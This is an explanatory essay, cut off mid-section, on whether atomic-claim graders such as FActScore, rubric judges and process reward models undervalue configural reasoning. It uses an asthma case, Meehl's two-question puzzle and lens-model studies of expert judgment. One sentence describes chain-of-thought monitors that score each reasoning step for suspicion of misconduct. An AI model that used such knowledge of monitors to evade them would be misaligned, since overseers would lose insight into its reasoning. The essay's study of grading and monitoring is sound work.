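# Do atomic-claim graders undervalue configural and holistic reasoning?

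## What atomic-claim graders do and what configural reasoning is

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have more text to grade than people can read, so they leave much of the grading to other models. One common method is to break an answer into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to judge true or false without the text around them, then judge each one separately and combine the judgments into a single grade with a fixed formula. A person or system that works this way is an atomic-claim grader. A holistic grader instead reads the whole text and gives one overall judgment. The two can give different grades when the value of a piece of reasoning depends on how its considerations combine, because a grader that judges claims one at a time may never look at the combination.

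Suppose a doctor writes this about a patient in the middle of an asthma attack:

> The patient is breathing 30 times a minute. Carbon dioxide in the arterial blood is 40 mmHg, which is in the normal range. The breathing muscles are tiring. Call intensive care.

Fast breathing removes carbon dioxide from the blood, so early in an asthma attack the level falls below normal. If the muscles then tire, the level may rise back to normal or beyond, and the case report *Severe hypocapnia-induced coma in an asthma patient* describes this rise as a sign that breathing is about to fail. A reading of 40 mmHg is therefore healthy in somebody breathing quietly but an emergency in this patient. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, likewise classes an attack as severe when the breathing rate is above 25 breaths a minute, and as life-threatening when a patient with severe asthma has a "normal"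 carbon dioxide reading of 35 to 45 mmHg.

An atomic-claim grader checks each claim in the note against the patient's chart. The breathing rate and carbon dioxide reading match the chart, and 40 is in the normal range. The claim about tired muscles fails because the chart doesn't record them and nothing supports the claim when it is graded alone. "Call intensive care" is an instruction, which is neither true nor false, so the grader drops it. The note scores three out of four, or 0.75. A physician who read the whole note would score it higher because it catches what matters.

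A second doctor records the same rate and normal reading, and writes "Continue present treatment on the ward." All three factual claims are true, so the note scores 1.0, but the physician would fail it.

The example is invented and somewhat slanted to make the point. A checker given both the chart and the asthma criteria might well pass the claim about the muscles, but only by looking back at the other claims, which splitting is supposed to make unnecessary.

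### Splitting, scoring, combining

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) describes a pattern common to several such methods, which split a text into subclaims, score each against an outside source, and combine the results into one number or label.

Splitting an answer into atomic claims takes some judgement. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, require an atomic claim to be indivisible, faithful to the original, checkable, and independent of context. Their annotators cut each answer into sentences, set aside opinions and instructions, and split only the factual sentences. They got 4,956 claims from 500 answers, about ten per answer. To make claims independent of context, they replaced pronouns with names, so that "he" became "Stephen Hawking". This makes clear what a claim refers to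 but does not preserve how it bears on the claims around it, which is what mattered in the asthma note.

The best-known grader of this kind is FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for short biographies and checked the claims in them against Wikipedia. For a text $y$ the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{atomic claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{all atomic claims in } y}$$

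and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it agrees to answer. A biography with 30 claims, 20 of them supported, gets 66.7%. The systems of 2023 did poorly: 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

The formula assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. If every claim matters equally, a birthplace counts as much as a murder conviction. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because the assumptions hold reasonably well there, but even biographies could not always be split into claims that can be checked independently. Annotators were to label a claim "irrelevant" and remove it without checking if it was off topic or depended on an earlier claim that had turned out to be unsupported. Irrelevant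 claims made up roughly a tenth of ChatGPT's output and a seventh of InstructGPT's. Those two models rarely went off topic, so most of these claims must have depended on an unsupported one. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator and lower the score.

The score also depends on which splitter breaks the text into claims. Wanner and colleagues ran several splitters on the same set of biographies. One produced an average of 20 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, while another produced 42. The FActScores also varied by splitter.

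Rubric graders follow the same pattern but score criteria instead of claims. A rubric is a list of these criteria, often weighted. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives a judge model one criterion per request. When the weights $w_i$ are positive, the grade is $\sum w_i v_i / \sum w_i$, where each $v_i$ is the verdict on one criterion, between 0 and 1.

A process reward model scores each step of another model's reasoning. A rule then combines these scores into a grade for the whole chain, for example by multiplying them or taking the lowest. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), steps are scored because a model can reach the right answer through faulty logic, which a grade on the answer alone would miss.

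A step-by-step monitor checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of misconduct. It gives each step a suspicion score and raises an alarm when, for example, the highest score passes a threshold.

### Why people split

The most obvious reason to split an answer into atomic claims is that the grader then has to check every part, including the dull middle of a long answer. Splitting also allows partial credit. In ChatGPT's biographies, an average sentence held 4.4 claims, and 40% of sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. A grader who must pass or fail a whole sentence can't mark those mixed sentences accurately. Min and colleagues give the example of two biographies, scoring 66.7% and 10%, that would both get zero from a grader who required everything to be right.

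Small claims also make grading cheaper, because a machine can check them. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, since each one contained some 26 to 41 claims. The automatic method retrieves a few passages from Wikipedia, shows them to a model along with the claim, and asks whether the claim is true or false. The best versions came within two percentage points of the human score for each system, and Min and colleagues used them on 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. Some of that accuracy came from errors cancelling out. ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims, but it tended to err toward "supported", so its totals were too high for some systems. A weaker judge with balanced errors often came closer to the human score.

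The saving is relative to human readers, not to a model that reads the text once. Judging one criterion at a time multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria, though Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that the bill rises by much less. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) found that a holistic judge used fewer tokens (the word fragments by which model use is priced) than one that split the answer, and was more accurate on two datasets where completeness counted.

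Splitting an answer into claims also shows where it went wrong. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sends the false claims, with the evidence against them, to a second model for rewriting. In its worked example, the share of supported claims rises from 0.42 to 0.93. An overall grade alone would not identify which claims to rewrite. Separate scores can also expose weak criteria. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two judge models apply the same rubrics to research reports, the judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15% of those about enumeration and depth. One would expect yes-or-no verdicts on isolated criteria to be least reliable for critical analysis, but the comparison cannot show whether the disagreement came from isolating the criteria or from the subject itself.

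The remaining reason is that human raters are prone to a halo effect, in which one general impression colours every score, so that a fluent essay also gets high marks for accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch give this as a reason to put each criterion in its own request. It is less clear how much today's AI judges need this protection. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares four ratings of the same summaries: coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency. Crowd workers' four scores were so closely correlated that they almost amounted to a single score. Experts separated the criteria, and two AI judges did so about as sharply, though they grouped the criteria differently. In essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports wide variation among 12 AI judges and no credible evidence that their halo effect exceeds that of trained humans. It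 leaves the question open until the test is repeated with judges and humans scoring the same essays on the same scale.

Trait scores can be correlated without any grading error. Good writers tend to be good at several things at once, and *LLM Judges as Raters* warns that most of the raw correlation between trait scores reflects this. Also, if one feature of an answer changes what another is worth, a competent grader's score for one should influence its score for the other. Scoring each trait in a separate request would suppress that influence along with the halo effect.

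### Configural and holistic judgment

Reasoning is configural when what one consideration means depends on which others are present. For example, a carbon dioxide reading of 40 mmHg is reassuring in one patient and alarming in another. This dependence can be stated explicitly, and the rule in BMJ Best Practice would fit in two lines of computer code. An attack that already counts as severe is classed as life-threatening if carbon dioxide is between 35 and 45 mmHg, and an attack is classed as near-fatal if carbon dioxide is above that range.

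"Holistic" describes a judgment given all at once, on the whole case. A clinician's gestalt, an overall impression formed without a formal score, is holistic, and the clinician may have no written rule for it. The judgment may not be configural, though. Someone who glances at five symptoms and says "seven out of ten" could simply be adding quickly. So evidence that experts judge holistically is not by itself evidence that they judge configurally, and a simple formula might match an expert's verdicts even if the expert cannot state a rule.

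The AI literature uses "holistic" inconsistently. Chen and colleagues sort rubrics into holistic ones, which yield a single overall judgment, analytic ones, which score several dimensions, and atomic ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Rao and Callison-Burch call a judge holistic if it reads the whole rubric at once, even though it still returns one verdict per criterion. If a fixed formula then combines those verdicts, such a judge belongs with the atomic-claim graders, although it has the whole rubric available while scoring.

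A rubric can contain a configural rule, because such a rule can be written down. A grader could mark "Recognises that a normal carbon dioxide reading is a danger sign in this patient" yes or no. Current advice on writing rubrics makes such criteria harder to arrive at but doesn't rule them out. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) has rubric writers split any criterion that joins conditions with "and" into separate items. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically, requires each criterion to test one thing and to make sense without reference to any other criterion or verdict. A writer who follows both rules to the letter might easily end up with "notes the fast breathing" and "notes the normal carbon dioxide", and the second doctor would earn both points. The danger-sign criterion also follows the rules, but only a writer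 who already knew about the combination would think of including it. Nobody can add such a criterion to FActScore, because it takes its claims from the text being graded.

### Two errors, two questions

The grader made two kinds of error on the notes about the asthma patient. It undervalued the first note, giving sound reasoning too low a grade because the value of that reasoning lay in how its parts combined. It also overvalued the second note, whose faulty reasoning got too high a grade because each part passed. Together, these errors reversed the ranking, so a developer who kept the higher-scoring note would have kept the dangerous one.

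Whether either result counts as an error depends on what the grade is for. A grade can measure whether the claims in a text are true or whether they support its conclusion. FActScore measures only whether they are true, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, and they advise against using it where facts are nuanced or debatable. They illustrate its limits with a model's biography of Mary I of England. The biography scores well on precision, but it explains how Mary lost her place in the line of succession and never how she regained it, so the reader can't tell how she became queen. The high score is correct as a measure of the individual statements' accuracy, but it overvalues the biography if someone reads it as a grade for the whole account.

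Later versions of the formula are meant to reward completeness. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add a measure of recall, $\min(S/K, 1)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is a target, set at the median number of claims. This penalises an answer for saying too little, but it counts all supported claims equally, so a biography of Mary could reach the target with details of her household and not explain her accession.

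Checking support as one more claim requires the link between the evidence and the conclusion to be stated. In the asthma case, the link is that a normal carbon dioxide level in a severe attack suggests that the patient is tiring. That claim makes sense on its own and can be verified in a reference work, but the first doctor never wrote it because any colleague would supply it without thinking. A faithful splitter may not add it either, since Wanner and colleagues treat a subclaim that the original text does not make as a defect in the splitting.

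## What is lost when separately scored claims are added up

In 1950 the psychologist Paul Meehl described two true-or-false questions that together perfectly distinguish people with schizophrenia from people without it, though neither question helps on its own. *A Comparison of the Linear and a Configural Scoring Technique* (Koppin, 1968) recounts the example. On each question, half of each group answers "true", so neither answer alone changes the odds that someone has schizophrenia. Nearly everyone Meehl asked concluded that accurate prediction was impossible.

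In Meehl's example, the answers to two questions together perfectly predict who has schizophrenia, because people without it always answer both questions the same way and people with it always answer them differently.

| Answers | Group | Number of "true" answers |
|---|---|---|
| true, true | no schizophrenia | 2 |
| false, false | no schizophrenia | 0 |
| true, false | schizophrenia | 1 |
| false, true | schizophrenia | 1 |

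Adding up the answers loses this. The average total is 1 in both groups, and weighting the questions doesn't help, because if "true" is worth $w_1$ points on one question and $w_2$ on the other, both groups average $(w_1 + w_2)/2$. With groups of equal size, the best-fitting weighted sum gives everybody a 50% chance of schizophrenia. A total of exactly 1 does identify the people with schizophrenia, but only if a middling score is read as a worse sign than either a high or a low one, and grades aren't read that way.

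Adding the separate scores leaves out their product. If "true" is 1 and "false" is 0, then $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ equals 1 for everyone with schizophrenia and 0 for everyone else. The last term is the interaction, which is the part of the joint effect that remains after adding the separate effects.

A written plan can have the same structure as Meehl's made-up numbers. For example, a plan for a new road might have one instruction telling northbound drivers to keep left and another telling southbound drivers to keep left. Keeping right would work equally well, as long as both instructions match. A grader who scores each instruction separately has no reason to prefer this plan to one with mismatched instructions, which would cause head-on collisions.

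### Risks that compound

More often, each consideration matters alone and matters more when combined with others. Suppose a disease strikes 1% of people with neither of two risk factors, 3% with only factor A, 4% with only factor B, and 20% with both, and that the four groups are the same size. People with A then have an average risk of 11.5%, against 2.5% for people without it, so A gets a weight of 9 percentage points in a sum. The same calculation gives B a weight of 10. The best-fitting sum starts from the overall average of 7%, then adds half of each factor's weight if the factor is present and subtracts half if it is absent.

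| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk | 1% | 3% | 4% | 20% |
| Best additive fit | −2.5% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 16.5% |

The fit gives an impossible risk of −2.5%, but it ranks the groups correctly and accounts for about 79% of the variance between them. (The squared distances of the actual risks from 7 sum to 230, and the squared errors of the fit to 49.) It works as well as the actual risks for deciding which group to screen first, but a clinic that used it to treat everyone whose risk is above 18% would treat nobody. If these were grades, the answer that combined both considerations would get too little, and the answers with only one would get about twice what they deserved.

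Equal group sizes also make the sum look more accurate. If one person in ten has each factor, independently of the other, only 1% of people have both. The best sum then accounts for 64% of the variance and predicts a joint risk of 8.7%, because it mostly has to fit the people with neither factor. Someone who estimated each factor's effect from people with only that factor would do even worse, adding 2 points for A and 3 for B to the baseline of 1 and predicting 6%. A rubric writer who weights each criterion by what it is worth on its own is in much the same position.

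Asbestos and smoking are a real example of such a pair. In 1979 Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman published lung cancer death rates for insulation workers, who handled asbestos, and for other men. Per 100,000 man-years there were about 11 deaths among men with neither exposure, 58 among non-smokers who worked with asbestos, 123 among smokers without asbestos exposure, and 602 among men with both. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline predicts only 170 deaths for men with both.

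Multiplying the two effects does much better. Asbestos raised the rate about fivefold and smoking about elevenfold, which together predict a rate of 634. A statistician working with the logarithms of the rates would find almost no interaction, because multiplying rates means adding their logarithms. So an interaction can depend on the scale, but not all interactions do. Garcia Marques (2014) recounts a demonstration by Loftus that stretching or squeezing the scale can't remove a crossover, where the effect of one factor reverses direction depending on the other. Meehl's questions cross over in this way. If the answer to one question is "true", a "true" on the other rules schizophrenia out, but if the first answer is "false", a "true" on the other makes schizophrenia certain. The two risk examples don't cross. A developer whose grader misses only interactions that depend on the scale could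 correct it by converting totals into grades along a curve, but no such curve would work for Meehl's pair.

### When adding is good enough

In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan made the best-known case for adding up cues. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, summarises their argument as saying that if the cues are "conditionally monotone", a more complicated rule will explain little more variance than a sum, even if the sum is wrong. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, defines the condition as being able to scale the cues so that a higher value on each predicts a higher outcome, whatever the values of the others. The size of that increase may still depend on the other cues.

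*Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes an experiment in which experimenters gave each ellipse a value based on its size $i$, eccentricity $j$ and greyness $k$, using the formula $ij + jk + ik$. Every term is a product, so no feature adds value by itself. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three features correlated 0.97 with the true values, because raising $i$ by one unit adds $j + k$ to the value, which is always a gain when the scores are positive.

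A high correlation doesn't prove that the sum is the right rule, though. Birnbaum (1973) fitted a linear model and an incorrect multiplicative model to perfectly additive data on the attractiveness of jobs. The linear model correlated 0.933 with the data, and the multiplicative model correlated 0.998. The linear model did worse because it fitted straight lines to cue effects that were curved.

Dawes gives two further reasons why sums hold up, both involving error. Random error in the recorded outcome weakens every cue's correlation by the same proportion, so the relative weights survive. Error in the cues makes the best rule for combining them look more like a sum. Suppose an answer is good only if two claims are both true, each claim is true half the time, and the grader's verdicts are perfect. The chance that the answer is good is then 100% if both claims pass and zero otherwise, and the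 best sum accounts for 67% of the variance in those chances. If each verdict is right only 80% of the time, the chance is 64% when both claims pass, 16% when one does and 4% when neither does, and the best sum accounts for 85%. A rule more complex than a sum therefore adds less when the grader's verdicts are unreliable. The same noise does not make Meehl's questions additive, but only weakens the signal in their agreement.

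Adding cues can also reveal predictive value that no single cue shows. Dawes tried a crude formula for marital happiness, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. In one group of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and only two of the 30 happy ones did. In a later group of 27, the difference correlated 0.40 with rated happiness, although neither rate was a significant predictor by itself. A subtraction is a weighted sum, so a grader that recorded both rates would lose nothing by adding them with opposite signs.

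The argument fails once a cue can change direction. Edgell, Harbison and colleagues give a case between Meehl's and the ellipses in *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*. A doctor must distinguish two equally common strains of flu using two tests, each with a result of 1 or 2. When test B reads 1, test A is strong evidence, and the chance of the first strain is 90% or 10%, depending on A's result. When B reads 2, A gives no information and the chance is 50% either way. B by itself also leaves the chance at 50%, so the best sum gives B no weight and puts the chance at 70% or 30%, depending on A.

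That sum captures half of the variance. It still leads to as many correct diagnoses as the full rule, 70% in both cases, because where B makes A uninformative, the doctor can only guess under either rule. But with the sum, the doctor can't tell which diagnoses are 90% certain and which are no better than a coin toss. A developer who tested a grader only on how often it picked the right answer would not notice this loss.

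For graders of written reasoning, the weak point in the argument is the assumption that cues are coded so that more is better. Dawes credits people with choosing the right cues and coding them this way, and leaves only the adding to the formula. An atomic-claim grader codes claims by whether they are true. If the grade is meant to measure accuracy, more truth is always better and the assumption holds. It is less safe when the grade is meant to measure whether a text supports its conclusion, as the normal carbon dioxide reading in the asthma notes shows. Even correcting a mistake can make an answer worse. For example, if two sign errors in a calculation cancel, fixing only one of them makes the result wrong.

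### Interactions in real data

Psychologists spent much of the 1950s and 1960s looking for scoring methods that would pick up what Meehl had described. Ardie Lubin and Hobart Osburn proposed the most direct method, which was to sort people by their complete pattern of answers and score each pattern by the average outcome of the people who gave it. *The Use of Configural Analysis for the Evaluation of Test Scoring Methods* (1957) uses this approach to work out what conditions the pattern averages must meet for simpler methods, such as total scores and regression, to be as valid as possible.

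In theory, scoring by pattern is better than using a sum, but it requires many people. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 answer patterns, so getting at least ten people for each pattern takes more than ten thousand people, and many more if some patterns are rare.

The practical results were poor. Koppin describes a study by Lunneborg, who added combinations of answers as extra variables to a 14-item inventory. A statistical analysis found no more underlying dimensions than in the single answers. Koppin's own pattern-based scoring of a motivation test, tried on 256 eleventh-grade boys, predicted school grades no better than the ordinary total when each was combined with a verbal reasoning score. The correlations, 0.693 and 0.685, did not differ significantly. The pattern scores were also less reliable, with a correlation of 0.56 between two halves of the test, compared with 0.71 for the ordinary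 scores.

The most heavily studied data compare psychiatric patients' scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, with their diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. For decades nobody published a nonlinear rule that beat a simple sum of five scales. Ganzach eventually improved on the sum by adding two measures of "scatter", which is how unequal a patient's scores are within a group of related scales. Under the diagnostic system of the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so one high score and one low score could be stronger evidence of psychosis than two moderate ones. The gain was real but small. The correlation with the diagnosis rose from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another.

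Gains of that size are compatible with a large interaction. In the invented disease with risks of 1, 3, 4 and 20%, the true risks have a correlation of only 0.30 with who falls ill, since four in five people stay well even in the highest-risk group. The best sum has a correlation of 0.26. A study may therefore find a difference of only 0.04 even when the sum predicts a risk of 16.5% for a group whose true risk is 20%.

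Medicine has more comparisons of this kind. Researchers often test logistic regression, which in its plain form converts a weighted sum into a probability, against machine-learning methods that can find interactions on their own. A 2019 systematic review led by Evangelia Christodoulou collected 282 such comparisons from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the two kinds of model were, on average, equally good at distinguishing patients who had the outcome from those who did not. Machine learning did better only in the comparisons with a high risk of bias. Half of the studies had about 1,250 patients or fewer, which is a small sample for finding interactions, so the review is better evidence that interactions are hard to exploit than that they are absent.

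Koppin explains the failures in psychology by arguing that configural information is unlikely to turn up in tests designed to have their items added up. Meehl's puzzle shows the same problem, since the usual way of choosing test items would reject both of his questions for having no validity. However, *Multiplex Hypergraph Modeling of Higher Order Structures in Psychometric Networks* (2026) applies a newer kind of analysis to eating-disorder scales and reports groups of items that together carry more information than the sum of their separate contributions, in patterns that differ by diagnosis. This joint information needn't improve the prediction of any outcome.

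None of these data are written arguments. The failure to find useful combinations in personality tests may not carry over to a model's answer, because nobody screens its sentences beforehand for whether each one predicts quality by itself. Still, that failure puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that adding scores must lose a great deal.

### Multiplying, or taking the lowest score

A grader can combine scores without adding them. The table below applies three aggregation rules to three chains of reasoning, with each step scored between 0 and 1. The average is the sum divided by the number of steps.

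| Chain | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 19 steps at 1.0 and one at 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 steps at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

Each rule ranks a different chain first. Averaging puts the chain with a probable blunder on top, because its nineteen good steps offset the bad one. This matters more when a developer trains a model on the total. Multiplying the scores puts the shortest chain first, and taking the minimum puts the long chain with no weak step first.

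If each score is the probability that a step is right and errors are independent, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is right. But errors in reasoning often aren't independent. If the only possible error is a misreading of the question that would spoil all twenty steps together, the chain with steps at 0.95 is right 95% of the time, not 36%. Without knowing how the errors are related, one can say only that the chain's probability of being right is between 0 and 95%, so the minimum score is the most optimistic estimate. The product also depends on how many steps the splitter divides the chain into. If it divided the same chain into forty steps and each still scored 0.95, the product would fall from 0.36 to 0.13.

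The right rule for combining scores depends on how a text's parts support its conclusion. Ganzach suggests that success in professional football may depend on a player's best skill, such as kicking or throwing, while success on an obstacle course may depend on the runner's worst. A mathematical proof is like the obstacle course, because one wrong step invalidates it. A case that rests on several independent lines of evidence is closer to football. If three lines each have a 50% chance of being sound, and any one would be enough, the conclusion has an 87.5% chance of being supported, but multiplying the scores gives 12.5%.

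Changing the rule doesn't solve Meehl's problem, however. Whether the rule adds the scores, multiplies them or takes the lowest, raising one step's score never lowers the grade. Grading Meehl's pair correctly requires a high grade for "false, false" and a low one for "true, false", so changing one "false" to "true" would have to lower the grade. Multiplying or taking the lowest also grades the two notes about the asthma patient worse than adding does. The single unsupported claim takes the better note from 0.75 to zero, while the dangerous note still gets 1.0.

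### Listing the combination as a claim

A defender of atomic grading can reply that nothing prevents a combination from being one of the items on the list. For Meehl's test, a third item, "the two answers agree", would give the right diagnosis every time. The reply is correct as mathematics. Koppin describes a general formula from the psychologist Paul Horst that treats every product of answers as a further item:

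$$T = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} w_{jk}\, x_j x_k + \sum_{j<k<l} w_{jkl}\, x_j x_k x_l + \dots$$

Lubin and Osburn proved that, for yes-or-no answers, a weighted sum with a term for every answer and every combination of answers can reproduce any pattern of scores. Any configural rule for yes-or-no claims can therefore be written as a weighted sum with enough terms.

The list of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of claims. Ten claims have 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Thirty claims, about as many as in one of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues graded, have 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations. A machine could check all the pairs but not all the combinations, and most of the combinations would be pointless to check anyway. Testing them all on past data and keeping the ones that seem to work is likely to select some that worked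 only by chance. If none of the 1,013 combinations mattered, about 50 would still pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance.

So someone has to name the combinations that matter, and even experts can name the wrong ones. Ganzach reports that Lewis Goldberg tested 65 nonlinear rules that clinicians used for reading the MMPI. Only one was significantly related to what a linear formula had left unexplained, which is no better than chance. Ganzach found the two useful scatter rules by analysing the judgments clinicians made about patients. This suggests the clinicians were responding to combinations missing from their stock of rules, so a rubric writer who asked them for a list might not have got the two that worked.

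People also give combinations too little weight when they have to discover them from experience. Edgell and colleagues had 181 students diagnose imaginary flu patients over 400 trials and showed them the right answer after each one. Single cues and combinations were equally informative, each with a validity of 0.2 on a scale where 0.5 would mean complete dependence. By the last 80 trials, students for whom one cue showed which of two others to trust gave single cues a weight of 0.16 and combinations 0.11. When one cue only determined whether one other cue was informative, students gave the combination a weight of 0.04 or 0.07.

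Even when a rubric includes the right combination of findings, the grade depends on how much weight that criterion gets. Suppose a rubric writer adds the danger-sign criterion for the asthma patient to the separate claims and weights every item equally. If the grader accepts that the first doctor's call to intensive care meets the criterion, that note now passes four items out of five and scores 0.80. The dangerous note passes three out of four and scores 0.75. The note that might save the patient now ranks higher, but by only 0.05. The dangerous note would score below 0.50 only if the new criterion counted for more than that note's three true claims combined.

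## How much expert judgment adds to a weighted sum of cues

If experts respond to combinations of cues that nobody has listed, their judgments should contain valid information that a weighted sum of the cues misses. Psychologists have looked for that information since the 1950s. In a typical study, clinicians rate a few hundred patients from a fixed set of test scores, a formula computes a weighted sum of the same scores, and the researcher compares both with the patients' actual diagnoses. The results roughly indicate how much information a grader could lose by adding up scores that an expert would have considered together.

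### The lens model equation

A judge can beat a sum, or lose to it, for several reasons at once. The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised a way to separate them, the lens model, and Ledyard Tucker gave it its present equation in 1964. The researcher fits two weighted sums to the same recorded cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the judge's ratings. In the notation of Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, the judge's accuracy is then

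$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $r_a$ | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcome |
| $R_e$ | Correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum that best predicts it |
| $R_s$ | Correlation between the ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts them |
| $G$ | Correlation between the predictions of the two sums |
| $C$ | Correlation between what the two sums leave over |

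Fitting the sums splits both the outcome and the ratings into a predicted part and a leftover part. Neither leftover correlates with any of the recorded cues, so the ratings can track the outcome only if the two sums correlate, which is the first product in the equation, or the two leftovers correlate, which is the second. The square roots measure how large the leftovers are.

$G$ is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the right relative weights, and $R_s$ is high when the judge sticks to those weights from case to case. Meehl's two true-or-false questions are an extreme case. No weighted sum predicts the diagnosis or the ratings of a clinician who has spotted the pattern. The first product is therefore zero, $C$ is 1, and the clinician is right every time.

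Valid configural judgment raises $C$, but so do valid cues that the researcher didn't record and valid nonlinear use of a single cue. Suppose a doctor rates how ill some patients are, and the researcher records their temperature, pulse and blood pressure. If the doctor worries more about a fast pulse when blood pressure is low, and is right to, $C$ goes up. It also goes up if the doctor just adds the three readings and then adds a point for grey skin, which the researcher didn't record. The same happens if the doctor correctly treats both high and low temperatures as bad signs, which involves only one cue. A positive $C$ therefore means that the judge had something valid that the sum lacked, but it may not have been a combination of cues.

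$C$ can also be small when configural judgment is excellent. The invented disease strikes 1, 3, 4 or 20% of people, depending on which of two risk factors they have. A doctor who knows all four risks exactly combines the factors as well as anyone could, yet has a $C$ of only 0.14. This is because the weighted sum already captures most of the interaction, and most of the variation it leaves unexplained is luck. The doctor's ratings correlate 0.30 with who falls ill, and the second product contributes 0.06 of that.

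### Accuracy across 259 tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth gathered lens model results from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. The papers covered 259 tasks, among them forecasting hail, diagnosing pneumonia and choosing life insurance salesmen, and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The average accuracy was 0.55. The other averages were 0.81 for $G$, 0.79 for $R_e$, 0.80 for $R_s$ and 0.05 for $C$. Putting them into the equation gives

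$$0.81 \times 0.79 \times 0.80 \;+\; 0.05 \times 0.61 \times 0.60 \;\approx\; 0.51 + 0.02$$

The total is a little under 0.55 because multiplying averages is not the same as averaging products. Together, valid configural judgment and unrecorded cues added about 0.02 to the judges' accuracy.

That may be an underestimate. Many of the papers gave no value for $C$, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for them, which they call reasonable given how the experimenters generated the data. If an experimenter generates outcomes by adding the cues and some random noise, there is nothing beyond that sum for a judge to find, and zero is correct. But then the average partly reflects which tasks experimenters chose to build, since four-fifths of them were laboratory tasks. If half of the values for $C$ were zeros of this kind, the measured ones would average 0.10 and add about 0.04.

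Results also differ between kinds of task, which the average doesn't show. In the table below, the column "Added by $C$" comes from putting each group's averages into the equation.

| Tasks | Accuracy of judges | $C$ | Added by $C$ | Accuracy of formulas fitted to the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Researcher gave the cues | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Judges found their own cues | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
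| Novice judges | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Expert judges | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

$C$ was about four times as high when judges had to identify the cues themselves as when the researcher supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth attribute this to the judges using information missing from the researchers' models. Experts had the highest $C$ of any group in the table, which is consistent with expertise being partly configural but also with experts noticing more.

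Looking for cues may have helped judges for reasons largely unrelated to $C$. In tasks with more than three cues, accuracy averaged 0.62 when judges found the cues themselves and 0.46 when they didn't. Much of that gap came from better weights, as $G$ was 0.80 when they searched and 0.67 when they didn't. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that searching caused the improvement.

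The last column of the table is the most awkward for anyone who trusts expert judgment. Researchers can take the weighted sum that best predicts a judge's ratings and let it rate the cases in the judge's place. The formula never sees an outcome during fitting. Everything it has comes from the judge, but it applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is simply $G R_e$. It loses whatever $C$ added and gains whatever the judge's inconsistency cost. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, worked out when the trade is worth making. The formula wins if

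$$G R_e (1 - R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The averages for all 259 tasks give 0.13 on the left side and 0.02 on the right. The judges would need a $C$ of about 0.35 to make the two sides equal. Experts come much closer, with a $C$ of 0.17 when they would need 0.23.

But a weighted sum can predict better than the judge it was fitted to even when the true rule isn't additive. Goldberg describes how people learned to estimate the values of the ellipses from earlier, which were made up entirely of products of cues. By the end of training, one person had learned something about this configural rule, and their estimates correlated 0.84 with the true values. A weighted sum fitted to those estimates correlated 0.89 with the true values.

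A rubric with weights taken from an expert's past grades is a formula of this kind. On this evidence, it might well combine scores better than the expert does. But someone still has to decide what to score and then score it, and the lens model starts after both steps are done.

### The dispute over personality profiles

The cleanest test of configural judgment used profiles from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each patient, the clinicians saw only the eleven scale scores used in the formula, so unrecorded cues can't explain a positive $C$.

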